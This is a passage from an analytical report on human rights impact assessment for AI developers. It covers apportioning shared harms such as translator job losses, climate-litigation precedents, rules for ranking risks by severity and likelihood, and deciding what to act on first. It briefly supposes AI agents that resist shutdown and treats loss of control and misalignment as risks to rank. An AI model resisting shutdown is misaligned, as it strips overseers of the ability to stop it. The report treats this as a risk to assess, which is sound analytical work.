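| Translators at the start | 40,000 |
| Translators five years later | 16,000 |
| Forecast for that year without the new AI models | 34,000 |
| Jobs missing because of the models | 18,000 |
| People who lost work because of the models and have found no comparable living two years later | 6,000 |
| The developer's part, by its 30% share of machine translation | 1,800 |
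| People who would have kept their living if this developer alone had stayed out | 180 |

The forecast of 34,000 is the least certain figure. Translation was already shrinking because of older software, and an assessor who used the starting figure as the baseline would attribute 6,000 too many lost jobs to the new models. The 18,000 missing jobs also overstate the number of people harmed, because some translators retired and nobody replaced them, and others moved to work they liked just as much. The right to work in the 1966 Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does not promise anyone a particular trade. The human rights impact is on the 6,000 who can't earn a comparable living. They are 15 per cent of the original group, which is enough for a B for scope on the Danish scale.

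In the last two rows, the figure of 1,800 is the developer's share of the harm in proportion to its market share, on the rough assumption that every translated page displaces the same amount of work. Some uses, such as a tourist translating a menu, displace no work, so it would be better to count only sales to businesses that used to hire translators. The figure of 180 is the harm that would not have happened without the developer, assuming that competitors would have made 90 per cent of its sales.

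A company will prefer the smaller number. But if its competitors are just as replaceable and make the same calculation, the whole industry accepts responsibility for only 600 people, and no company accepts it for the other 5,400 who lost their living. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* identifies the mistake in this reasoning. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes no difference. The smaller number is still useful because it shows that withdrawing alone would help very few translators, so the developer should look for measures that also bind its competitors.

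Studying translators alone also understates the harm, because those who lose their work depend on jobs in other occupations. They might retrain as editors, language teachers or customer service agents. If the same models also reduce the number of those jobs, more than 6,000 people will fail to find a comparable living, and retraining will no longer work as a remedy. The assessor should therefore look at the jobs that displaced people would normally move into.

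*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows this path to the point where people displaced from paid work can no longer afford to survive. It places much of the remedy outside the model, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. That is reasonable but incomplete, because a developer still decides whether to advertise its product as a way to lay off staff.

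### What climate law decided about one company's share

Climate change is the nearest precedent, since millions of emitters cause it together. The Guiding Principles don't mention it, but in June 2023 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts that reports to the Human Rights Council, explained how they apply. Its paper, *Climate Change and the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, says companies should include climate impacts throughout their due diligence and judge their severity by the usual three criteria. They should identify the emissions from their own operations, the energy they buy, and the rest of their value chain, which for an oil company includes customers burning the oil. They should stop the impacts they cause or contribute to and use their influence over business partners to reduce the rest. The Working Group also calls for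 collective action by industries and rejects carbon offsets. It gives no formula for calculating one company's share of responsibility for a flood or a drought.

The Philippine Commission on Human Rights faced that question after Greenpeace Southeast Asia, typhoon survivors and others filed a petition in 2015 against 47 producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. In its 2022 inquiry report, the Commission found that the companies' contribution to climate change was substantial and measurable. It had no power to award damages and did not divide the harm among the 47. Much of its criticism concerned the companies' conduct. It found that they had known early that their products were dangerous and had wilfully obscured the science, which could make them liable under existing law.

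In 2021, the District Court of The Hague went further in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, ordering Shell to cut its group's emissions by a net 45 per cent by the end of 2030, compared with 2019 (Taylor Wessing, *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift*, 2024). The court used the Paris Agreement and the Guiding Principles to interpret the general duty of care in Dutch law, according to HFW's *Milieudefensie v Shell*. The judges accepted that Shell could not solve the problem alone, but held that it was still responsible for its part. Shell had to achieve the cut in its own emissions and make serious efforts to reduce those of its suppliers and customers.

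The Court of Appeal overturned the order on 12 November 2024 but kept the duty. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) summarises the court's holding that all companies must do their part, especially those whose products have contributed to climate change. The court would not set a percentage because it found too little agreement in climate science on a figure for an individual company, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*, which gives the claimant's view. DutchNews.nl's *Shell wins appeal in landmark greenhouse gas climate case* (2024) quotes the court's doubt that an order against Shell alone would reduce emissions. Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel it buys from others, and another trader would sell it instead. The figure of 180 translators is based on the same reasoning.

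The question remains open because the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case in May 2026, had not ruled by 13 October, according to *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026), a post on a website critical of Shell. On 25 June, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions of customers who burn its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). Milieudefensie says in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'* that the French judges rejected the arguments that the company has no influence over those emissions and that a duty would achieve nothing.

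Brazilian prosecutors have tried the other method, dividing the harm by each actor's share. Exame's *Shell é alvo de ação de R$ 541 milhões por impacto climático* (2026) reports that they are claiming 541 million reais from Shell Brasil for the 2024 floods in Rio Grande do Sul, which killed 183 people. The claim is based on an estimate that Shell Brasil's parent company accounts for about 2 per cent of historical emissions worldwide. No court has yet accepted that calculation.

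As in these cases, an AI company is responsible for its own conduct even when others contribute to the harm, its assessment should cover what customers do with its product, and hiding what it knows makes its position worse. But an AI company's share of the harm is harder to calculate. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, so researchers can add up a company's emissions and compare them with a global limit. Columbia Law School's *Milieudefensie v Shell* (2024) explains that the claimants in the Dutch case derived Shell's fair share from a global carbon budget. AI has no comparable unit, since a million queries to a model might displace a thousand translators or none, and no treaty sets a limit on lost livelihoods. Judges could not agree on a percentage even with the data of climate science, so a developer should be wary of putting a precise one in its own assessment.

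### The UN human rights office's 2026 report

In June 2026, the UN human rights office presented a report on AI and human rights due diligence to the Human Rights Council's 62nd session. The report describes some AI risks as "systemic, large-scale and difficult to detect", according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, a summary of the advance version. "Systemic" here means that the harm runs through a whole system, which differs from the EU's legal term "systemic risk". CADE's later summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, adds that due diligence must be able to address collective and cumulative harms as well as individual ones.

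The report gives reasons why such harms escape notice. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that when one system makes everybody's decisions, a small error rate can quickly affect an entire population. The companies that supply the chips, data, labelling and cloud services are often in different countries, so no government oversees the whole chain. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* states that due diligence also has to capture the combined effects of many AI agents.

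The office addressed the report to states, asking them to regulate developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure providers, and to forgo AI in areas such as policing and welfare where they cannot reduce serious risks. García Salamanca notes that the duty arises when harm is foreseeable, so a government can't claim it did not foresee dangers already documented in the scientific literature. Like General Comment 36, the report does not bind developers, but it weakens any claim that cumulative harms fall outside due diligence.

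Addressing states is also practical because a government can count every displaced translator and require all developers to report their sales, while a single developer has data only on its own customers. Where public statistics on the total exist, a company does best to use them and concentrate on describing its own part.

### Entering a shared harm on one company's list

The Guiding Principles distinguish between causing an impact, contributing to it, and being linked to it through a business partner. Contribution fits most societal harms. The United Nations Interpretive Guide gives the example of a company that markets sugary food to children and so contributes to child obesity, which has many other causes. Under the commentary to Principle 19, a contributor should stop or prevent its own contribution and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm.

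Without a minimum threshold for contribution, every shop with a chatbot would have to list the decline of employment as a harm. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* (2018) sets one by requiring that a contribution be substantial, which excludes minor or trivial ones. It also takes into account how far the company encouraged the harm and could have foreseen it. A developer with 30 per cent of the market easily meets this threshold. It should list the harm even if competitors are available, for the reason given in the translators example.

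Once the harm is on the list, the assessor should grade its severity by what happens to the people affected and record the company's part separately. A translator who loses her living is no better off because four developers contributed to it, so multiplying the severity by the company's market share would understate the harm to her. An entry might read: "Our models and those of other developers contribute to about 6,000 translators losing their livelihoods. We supply roughly 30 per cent of machine translation in the country. If we withdrew alone, competitors would probably take over most of the work." All four companies can list the same 6,000 people, provided that nobody adds the lists together. The entry should also give the baseline and a range for each figure, and separate what the company can change itself, such as its advertising, from what needs competitors or the government, such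 as a shared fund for retraining.

Gradual disempowerment as a whole can't be entered this way, because no one can yet say who would suffer first or how much a given developer would contribute. Parts of it can be entered whenever a group of people stands to lose something specific. The whole scenario belongs on the watch list, along with the observations that would move it up, such as a government beginning to draw most of its revenue from AI profits, or customers removing the last employee who could overrule the system. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their wealth to weaken the rules that protect people's influence, and the Working Group, in its climate note, tells companies not to seek undue political influence. A developer that lobbies against the rules protecting people's influence can list that lobbying as its own act, without apportioning responsibility, whatever its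 competitors do.

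## Combining severity and likelihood into a ranking

After judging the severity and likelihood of each harm, an assessor still needs a rule for combining the two judgements. Human rights guides and risk managers use several. These rules often produce similar rankings of ordinary harms, but they can produce nearly opposite rankings when one list includes both biased hiring tools and human extinction.

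### Four rules

In this table, S is a severity score, L is a likelihood score, p is a probability and h is the amount of harm the event would do.

| Rule | Formula | What tends to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-first ranking | Compare S, and compare L only where S is similar | The gravest harm, even if it is unlikely |
| Severity times likelihood | S × L | Moderate or grave harms that already happen |
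| Additive index | S + L | Depends on how many points each part can contribute |
| Expected harm | p × h | The largest harms, unless their probability is tiny |

Suppose a catastrophe scores 5 each for scale, scope and irremediability, with a likelihood of 1, and a common harm scores 3 on each criterion, with a likelihood of 5. The severity scores add up to 15 for the catastrophe and 9 for the common harm, so a severity-first ranking puts the catastrophe first. Multiplying these totals by likelihood gives 15 and 45, which puts the common harm first. Adding likelihood instead gives 16 and 14, which puts the catastrophe first again. If the catastrophe is a 0.1 per cent chance of a billion deaths, its expected harm is a million deaths, far more than almost any common harm causes.

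*Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) describes three other formulas: an average of likelihood and severity, one that highlights risks high on both, and a quadratic one that gives severity more weight. It leaves the choice to the people assessing the system.

Severity-first ranking can produce a circular order, depending on how the assessor defines "similar" severity. Suppose severity scores one point apart count as similar, and likelihood then decides. Harm A has a severity of 11 and a likelihood of 1, B has 10 and 3, and C has 9 and 5. B outranks A and C outranks B, because each is more likely and about as severe. But A outranks C, because it is two points more severe, so no harm ranks first. The assessor can prevent this by fixing severity bands in advance, such as 13 to 15 and 10 to 12, and using likelihood only to rank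 harms within a band.

### Which rule the texts support

The Guiding Principles and the Interpretive Guide support severity-first ranking, since low probability alone cannot lower a severe impact's rank. Neither text supplies a formula, so an assessor who adds up scores for scale, scope and irremediability goes beyond them. Adding can also rank a severe impact too low. One criterion is enough to make an impact severe, but a harm that scores 5, 1 and 1 totals 7 and ranks below one that scores 3, 3 and 3.

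The OECD's 2018 due diligence guidance gives likelihood a larger role. Under the guidance, companies are expected to order their work by both severity and likelihood, although severity is the predominant factor for human rights. The guidance also covers bribery, the environment and consumer protection, and a company that ranks human rights risks alongside these could easily apply the general rule to all of them.

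BSR writes in its guide to impact assessment that under the Guiding Principles, companies should first address the impacts that are "most severe and likely", or that delay would make irremediable. This is close to the OECD's general rule, but Principle 24 does not contain the words "and likely". BSR cites the UN and OECD texts together as the source of its criteria, which may explain the difference. It also defines salience as severity plus likelihood, whereas the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework puts severity first.

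Mass death with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening is severe but unlikely, so someone who takes BSR's paraphrase literally could rank it below everyday harms. It might still get priority under the clause about delay, since nobody can repair mass death afterwards.

Other practitioners use a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. NomoGaia's *Human Rights Risk Assessment Methodology for Phase 2 “Risk Scoping” under CS3D* provides one for single sites such as mines and plantations. CS3D is the European Union's directive on corporate due diligence. In the sample results for a farm, an impact on collective bargaining that is certain and of "high" severity counts as a high risk, while an impact on people's land that is uncertain but of "very high" severity counts only as "significant", one category lower. Likelihood outweighs severity here, the opposite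 of the UN's rule.

NomoGaia also excludes most catastrophes before the ranking begins, because it drops most unlikely risks from the final analysis. Even its lowest grade of likelihood is for events that have already happened at a comparable operation in a comparable region. In a workers' camp with poor hygiene, the assessor counts the spread of waterborne illness, but counts a possible cholera outbreak only if the area has already had one. This is sensible for a team that spends five days on a plantation and needs to find problems it can fix. In a ranking of frontier AI risks, the same rule would exclude loss of control until it had already happened at some company.

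### The Turing index

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, designed an additive rule for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, calculate it as follows:

Risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

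Gravity scores from 1 for moderate or minor harm to 4 for catastrophic harm, which includes loss of life. The number of people affected adds 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than a million. Likelihood adds from 1 for "unlikely" to 4 for "very likely". The three scores sum to between 2.5 and 10. A total of 5 or less is a low risk, 5.5 or 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

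Leslie and colleagues assign up to 6 points for severity and up to 4 for likelihood. They justify giving severity more weight by citing the UN human rights office's view that it is the predominant factor. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) objects that they never explain the 6-to-4 ratio, and that absolute numbers of affected people leave out context.

One step of likelihood counts as much as two steps in the number of people affected, so moving from "unlikely" to "possible" offsets a hundredfold fall in the number of victims. Human extinction scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is high but not very high. A very likely harm that is one grade less grave and affects 50,000 people scores 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, so it ranks above extinction.

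Leslie and colleagues add the scores instead of multiplying them because they treat the levels as roughly logarithmic, which means that each step multiplies the real quantity by some factor. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves:

log(p × h) = log p + log h

If both scales were fully logarithmic and had no limits, the additive index would be equivalent to the expected harm rule. A 0.1 per cent chance of a billion deaths would score −3 + 9 = 6, which corresponds to 10 to the power of 6, or a million, expected deaths. This does not work with the Turing scales because they stop too early. They give a 1 to every unlikely event, whether its probability is one in fifty or one in a billion, and a 2 to every toll above a million.

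Leslie and colleagues, however, use the index only at the start of a project, to decide how much assessment and consultation a system needs. In the later impact assessment, they follow the UN and either leave probability out or consider it only after severity. They also postpone remediability until then, because affected people can help judge it. If an unlikely harm still rates as high, they want experts and affected people to confirm that it is unlikely. A company that orders its final list by the index is using it for a task that Leslie and colleagues leave to the later assessment.

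Even careful designers can make mistakes with tables like this. Leslie and colleagues describe a serious, likely harm to fewer than 10,000 people as a high risk, but by their own numbers it scores 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

In November 2024, a Council of Europe committee adopted the HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment) methodology. It keeps the proposal's context-based risk analysis, stakeholder engagement and impact assessment, and follows them with a mitigation plan.

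### Six issues in four orders

A hypothetical developer has six issues on its list for the next five years. The numbers in this example are invented, but the likelihood levels follow BSR's scale, on which level 1 covers any probability up to 10 per cent and level 5 starts at 90 per cent.

| Issue | Harm over five years, if it happens | Probability | Scale, scope, irremediability | Likelihood level |
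|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 50,000 people find fake sexual images of themselves online | Certain | 4, 2, 4 | 5 |
| Self-harm linked to chatbots | 100 users die by suicide after a chatbot encouraged them | Certain | 5, 1, 5 | 5 |
| Discriminatory hiring tools | 500,000 applicants lose a fair chance of a job | Certain | 3, 3, 3 | 5 |
| Biological attack | 1 million people die | 0.1% | 5, 4, 5 | 1 |
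| Loss of control | 1 billion people die | 0.1% | 5, 5, 5 | 1 |
| Lost livelihoods | 100,000 people find no comparable living | 80% | 3, 2, 3 | 4 |

For the Turing index, the three fatal issues get 4 for gravity and the others get 3. Lost livelihoods count as "likely", the two catastrophes as "unlikely" and the rest as "very likely". Leslie and colleagues count everyone the system affects, so every impact in their sample table has the same number of people. Counting the victims of each issue separately, as this report does, tells the developer more.

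| Issue | Severity first | Severity × likelihood | Turing index | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1st (15) | 5th (15) | Joint 4th (7) | 1st (1,000,000) |
| Biological attack | 2nd (14) | 6th (14) | 6th (6.5) | 2nd (1,000) |
| Self-harm linked to chatbots | 3rd (11) | 1st (55) | Joint 1st (8.5) | 3rd (100) |
| Sexual deepfakes | 4th (10) | 2nd (50) | 3rd (8) | None counted |
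| Discriminatory hiring tools | 5th (9) | 3rd (45) | Joint 1st (8.5) | None counted |
| Lost livelihoods | 6th (8) | 4th (32) | Joint 4th (7) | None counted |

The two catastrophes rank highest under severity-first ranking but lowest when the developer multiplies severity by likelihood. The product also changes little with new evidence about them. If the probability of loss of control rose from 0.1 to 9 per cent, its score would stay at 15. At 50 per cent, it would score 45 and tie with discriminatory hiring. It would have to pass 70 per cent before it came first. It is unreasonable to require a 70 per cent chance of a billion deaths before ranking loss of control above discriminatory hiring.

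If the developer gives severity more weight by squaring its score before multiplying by likelihood, self-harm still ranks above loss of control, 605 to 225. The developer would have to raise severity to the sixth power for loss of control to come first.

Ranking by severity first and ranking by expected deaths give the same top three here. They would disagree if the probability of loss of control were below one in ten million, because loss of control would then cause fewer expected deaths than self-harm. They can also disagree when probabilities are less extreme. A fault certain to kill 10,000 people would cause ten times as many expected deaths as the biological attack, but severity-first ranking could still put the attack ahead because it would kill more people if it happened.

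The developer can use expected deaths to rank only half the list. To place the other issues, it needs an exchange rate between deaths and other harms. Suppose one death counts as much as w wrongful rejections by a hiring tool. The biological attack outranks discriminatory hiring if 1,000w is more than 500,000, so w must be above 500. To outrank discriminatory hiring, self-harm requires w to be above 5,000, and loss of control requires w to be above one half.

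Loss of control therefore outranks discriminatory hiring for anyone who thinks a death is worse than a rejected job application. The order of the other issues depends on how much weight a death gets relative to other harms, and human rights law doesn't set that weight because it has no hierarchy of rights. Leslie and colleagues go further and hold that nobody can reduce human rights risks to a quantified cost-benefit analysis. A company can avoid most of the difficulty by reporting expected deaths and the expected number of people harmed in other ways side by side. It then has to explain in words why it ranked one issue above another, which is better than hiding the weight in a formula.

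Self-harm linked to chatbots is the only issue in the top three under every rule, so the developer can confidently give it high priority without deciding which rule is right.

### Why multiplying scores misleads

Severity and likelihood scores are ordinal, which means they show the order of the levels but not how far apart they are. Multiplying the scores would count a harm at severity level 4 as twice as bad as an equally likely one at level 2, even though it is worse but not necessarily twice as bad.

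Multiplying severity by likelihood can produce a ranking that depends on how the severity levels are numbered. A level 5 harm with a likelihood of 1 scores 5, while a level 3 harm with a likelihood of 3 scores 9. Renumbering the five severity levels as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 keeps their order and changes no judgement about either harm, but the scores become 10,000 and 300, which reverses the ranking.

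The usual scales also compress large differences, and in the example they compress differences in severity more than differences in likelihood. Loss of control is a thousand times less likely than discriminatory hiring, and its likelihood score is one-fifth as high. It affects 2,000 times as many people and kills them rather than denying them a job, but its severity score is only 1.7 times as high.

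In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox Jr. showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. If the most severe risks on a list are also the least frequent, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A list that contains both extinction and biased hiring has that pattern. Leslie and colleagues cite Cox and later critics, and say they tested and calibrated their index with such objections in mind. They also expect later consultation to correct its coarse results.

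Risk matrices remain popular because they are quick, they make a team discuss every item, and they sort a hundred ordinary impacts acceptably well if none is vastly larger than the rest. NomoGaia argues that real probabilities are unavailable in any case, since no one can calculate the odds that a peaceful protest will end in violence the way they can calculate the odds of a poker hand.

That is a good reason not to claim a probability as precise as 3.7 per cent, but a weak one for using scales that give one in twelve and one in a million the same score. Likelihood levels that each cover a factor of ten would distinguish the two and require little more knowledge from the assessor. Large disasters need extra levels of scope anyway, and with both changes the assessor could add scores to get a rough version of expected harm.

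### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Noetel and his co-authors surveyed experts to try to put present harms and possible catastrophes on one scale. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 as a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated 24 risks, including toxic content, fraud, unemployment and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

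For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, included 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" harm up to a million, and "catastrophic" harm more than a million. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, so a loss of $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy also counted as catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, a research group that worked on the study, told experts to use the highest level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

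The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, along with AI misalignment, which is the closest of the 24 risks to loss of control. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
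|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Above 5% |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

"Mean severity" here already includes likelihood, so it differs from severity in the Guiding Principles. It multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds the results, which makes it a refined version of severity times likelihood, with the same weakness. A risk with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and an 80 per cent chance of negligible harm scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, while a risk certain to do substantial harm scores 3. If the harms are deaths, the lower-scoring risk has more than 200,000 expected deaths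 and the other has at most 99.

The figures also allow a severity-first ranking. All 24 risks could be catastrophic, so they tie on severity and are ranked by their chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to release unsafe systems, shares first place by mean severity but ranks below power centralization here. AI misalignment moves above false information and is roughly level with competitive dynamics. This puts misalignment near the top of the severity-first ranking, while it is outside the top five by mean severity, although both rankings use the same answers.

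An expected harm ranking is not possible, since a loss of $100 billion and the death of everyone alive both count as level 5.

The order changes again if the developer looks at what would remain after pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Competitive dynamics falls to 7 per cent. Environmental harm, at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11 per cent, are about level with weapons and cyberattacks, near the top of the list. However, the experts had to imagine the measures themselves and may have imagined quite different ones.

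In another question, all the experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralization at 23.5 per cent. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by mean severity. Noetel and his co-authors suggest that the experts may have been weighing something the severity scale didn't measure, or that risks outside their own fields stood out more.

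The rankings make the differences between risks look more certain than they are. The confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap, even though their estimates are almost nine points apart. Different groups of experts rated different risks, so part of any gap may reflect differences between the groups. The risk categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Finally, the severity levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. Noetel and his co-authors concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

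The percentages may well be too high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9^18). Noetel and his co-authors warn against this calculation because the outcomes are probably correlated, which would lower the total. Still, anyone who finds even half that figure implausible has reason to doubt some of the individual estimates.

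The experts in the Delphi study were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, requiring about 800 million deaths. An assessor can cite the Delphi study as evidence that specialists consider both present and future risks serious. Copying its percentages into an entry on mass death would be a mistake, because the experts could choose the top level without having any deaths in mind.

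### What an assessor should disclose

A company that sees the scores before choosing a rule can pick the one that gives the ranking it wants. For example, it can multiply severity by likelihood to rank unlikely catastrophes lower and avoid delaying a release, or rank by severity alone to focus attention on extinction rather than its hiring software. Companies should therefore choose the rule, severity bands and time period before anyone scores an issue, and publish all three with their reasons.

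The company should also publish the separate scores for scale, scope, irremediability and likelihood, since very different harms can have the same total. Each score should come with its definition and the population the assessor had in mind. Where the evidence supports only a range, such as a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 100, the company should publish the range and recalculate the ranking at both ends. If the order is the same, the uncertainty does not affect the ranking; otherwise, the company should state the value at which the order changes.

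Finally, readers need to see how the issues rank under other rules. The imaginary developer could write: "We ranked these issues by severity and used likelihood only to order issues within the same severity band. Loss of control came first and a biological attack second. If we had multiplied severity by likelihood, those two would have come last. Ranked by expected deaths, loss of control stays ahead of self-harm linked to chatbots unless the probability of loss of control is below one in ten million. Self-harm is among the top three under every rule we tried."

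## Deciding what to act on first and what can wait

A company that has ranked its risks still has to decide what to work on first. One job may take two weeks and another several years, and a harm ranked fourth may be repairable now but not by the spring. Principle 24 allows for this by letting a company act first on an impact either because it is among the most severe or because a late response would put it beyond repair.

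### What a delay can destroy

The second ground, delay, covers harms that the company could still repair today but might not be able to repair later, including fairly mild ones. This differs from irremediability as one of the three criteria for severity, which covers harms such as death that are irreparable however fast the company responds. The United Nations Interpretive Guide illustrates the delay rule with workers whose employer has dismissed them unfairly. At first the employer can give them their jobs back. If it takes a year to respond, some may have moved away to find work, and reinstatement becomes much harder.

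The UN human rights office also warns that a seemingly minor impact can grow into a serious abuse if the company neglects it, and that a delay may harm vulnerable groups disproportionately. The people affected often know best how long they can wait. Backer cites an example from Herencia-Carrasco, the case of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku against Ecuador, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided in 2012. Nobody had properly consulted the community, so the order of priorities did not reflect how irreparable the damage was from the community's point of view.

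The UN human rights office accepts delay in addressing potential impacts mainly when the harm could be repaired afterwards. Deaths in a pandemic could not be reversed, and extinction would leave no one to compensate.

The delay rule applies to extinction, even though extinction would be just as irreparable if the developer started work today, because a delay can take away the chance to prevent it. That chance may disappear long before anybody is hurt. For instance, once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, even if nobody misuses the model for another five years. The assessor should therefore record the last date on which the company can still stop the harm, as well as a guess about when the harm might happen.

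Present victims also lose options as time passes:

| Harm | What a year's delay may take away |
|---|---|
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant | The vacancy, and the records that would prove the mistake |
| Someone posts fake sexual images of a woman | The chance to remove them before others copy them to sites nobody can trace |
| A worker who labels violent material develops a psychological injury | Early treatment, and perhaps her job |
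| A translator loses her clients | Savings that would have paid for retraining |

The possibility of compensation through the courts is a weak reason to make these people wait, because they may not get it. A UN Human Rights Council document describes national legal remedies in this field as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile", and cross-border cases as harder still. An applicant in Nairobi who wanted to sue a developer in California would face those added difficulties.

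### When the urgent job is not the gravest one

Principle 24 joins its two grounds for priority with "or" and doesn't specify which takes precedence when they favour different tasks. How long each task would take can help decide which to do first.

Suppose one team must build both a tool that removes fake sexual images, which takes two weeks, and safeguards against biological misuse, which take 26. The invented figures from the ranking of six issues were 50,000 victims of fake images and 1,000 expected deaths from a biological attack, both over five years. If each job would end its harm completely, each week of delay adds about 190 victims for the image tool and about four expected deaths for the safeguards. Building the safeguards first delays the image tool by 26 weeks and adds about 5,000 victims, while building the image tool first delays the safeguards by two weeks and adds about eight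 expected deaths. The image tool should therefore go first unless one death counts for more than about 650 people finding fake images of themselves.

Reasonable people will disagree about that number. If the risk were loss of control instead of the biological attack, the same two-week delay would add about 7,700 expected deaths, and hardly anyone would start with the image tool. The calculation also assumes that the danger is the same every week. If the developer plans to release the dangerous model in a month, the safeguards need to be ready by then, so the team should probably start with them or postpone the release.

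### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a more general argument for caution before an irreversible loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land when nobody yet knows how much preserving it will be worth. An owner who builds can't get the land back if she later learns that it was precious, whereas preserving it leaves her free to build later. Preservation therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because it lets her use what she learns. The argument doesn't assume a dislike of risk, so it applies even to someone who cares only about the average outcome.

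A two-year example shows how this works for an AI developer. Publishing the weights of a medical model would save ten lives each year, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the model would also let someone kill 80 people in the second year. The developer can't recall the weights once they are public, but a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | If the model is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Average |
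|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 lives saved | 20 saved, 80 lost | 4 saved |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | 10 saved | 0 | 8 saved |

A developer that compares only the first two rows will publish, since saving four lives is better than saving none. Waiting does twice as well, even though it gives up the ten lives that the model would have saved in the first year. With these figures, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger, *p*, is above one in seven:

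10(1 − *p*) > 20 − 80*p*

The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the developer learns. If the test caught only half of dangerous models, waiting would save one life on average, and publishing immediately would be better. A company that delays a release for a year should be able to say what it expects to learn and how reliable the answer will be.

Comparing lives saved with lives lost, as in this example, needs some care in a human rights assessment. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) repeats the ban on using benefits to offset harms, but accepts that a company may have to make trade-offs where people's rights conflict. Here the patients' right to health conflicts with the potential victims' right to life, so the developer may consider both when it chooses a date, but may not treat the patients as a reason to do nothing about the danger.

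Arrow and Fisher's argument supports whichever choice leaves more options open, and taking a precaution doesn't always do that. For example, if a developer abruptly withdraws a diagnostic tool as a precaution, clinics that have already dismissed their specialists can't rehire them immediately. A company can also reasonably wait for more information when it can repair any harm done in the meantime, such as by refunding a billing error.

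Waiting for more information is much harder to defend when that information might come only from the disaster itself. If a developer waits for proof that its agents resist shutdown before building a reliable way to shut them down, the proof might be an agent that nobody can stop. In the case of extinction, nobody would be left to use what was learned.

BSR also rejects "risk tolerance", the practice of accepting a certain amount of risk and doing little or nothing about it. A risk that can wait therefore stays on the list. The company should record why it is waiting, when it will review the risk again, and what event would make it act sooner.

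### Repairing and preventing at the same time

Many conflicts over priority disappear because repairing actual impacts and preventing potential ones are different kinds of work. Evaluators, biologists and security engineers can help prevent a biological attack. A woman who wants fake images of herself taken down needs a complaint handler, and perhaps a lawyer and a counsellor. Moving the counsellor to the biosecurity team would not make an attack less likely. Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles calls for a company to assign responsibility for its impacts to the right level and function, and to budget enough for an effective response.

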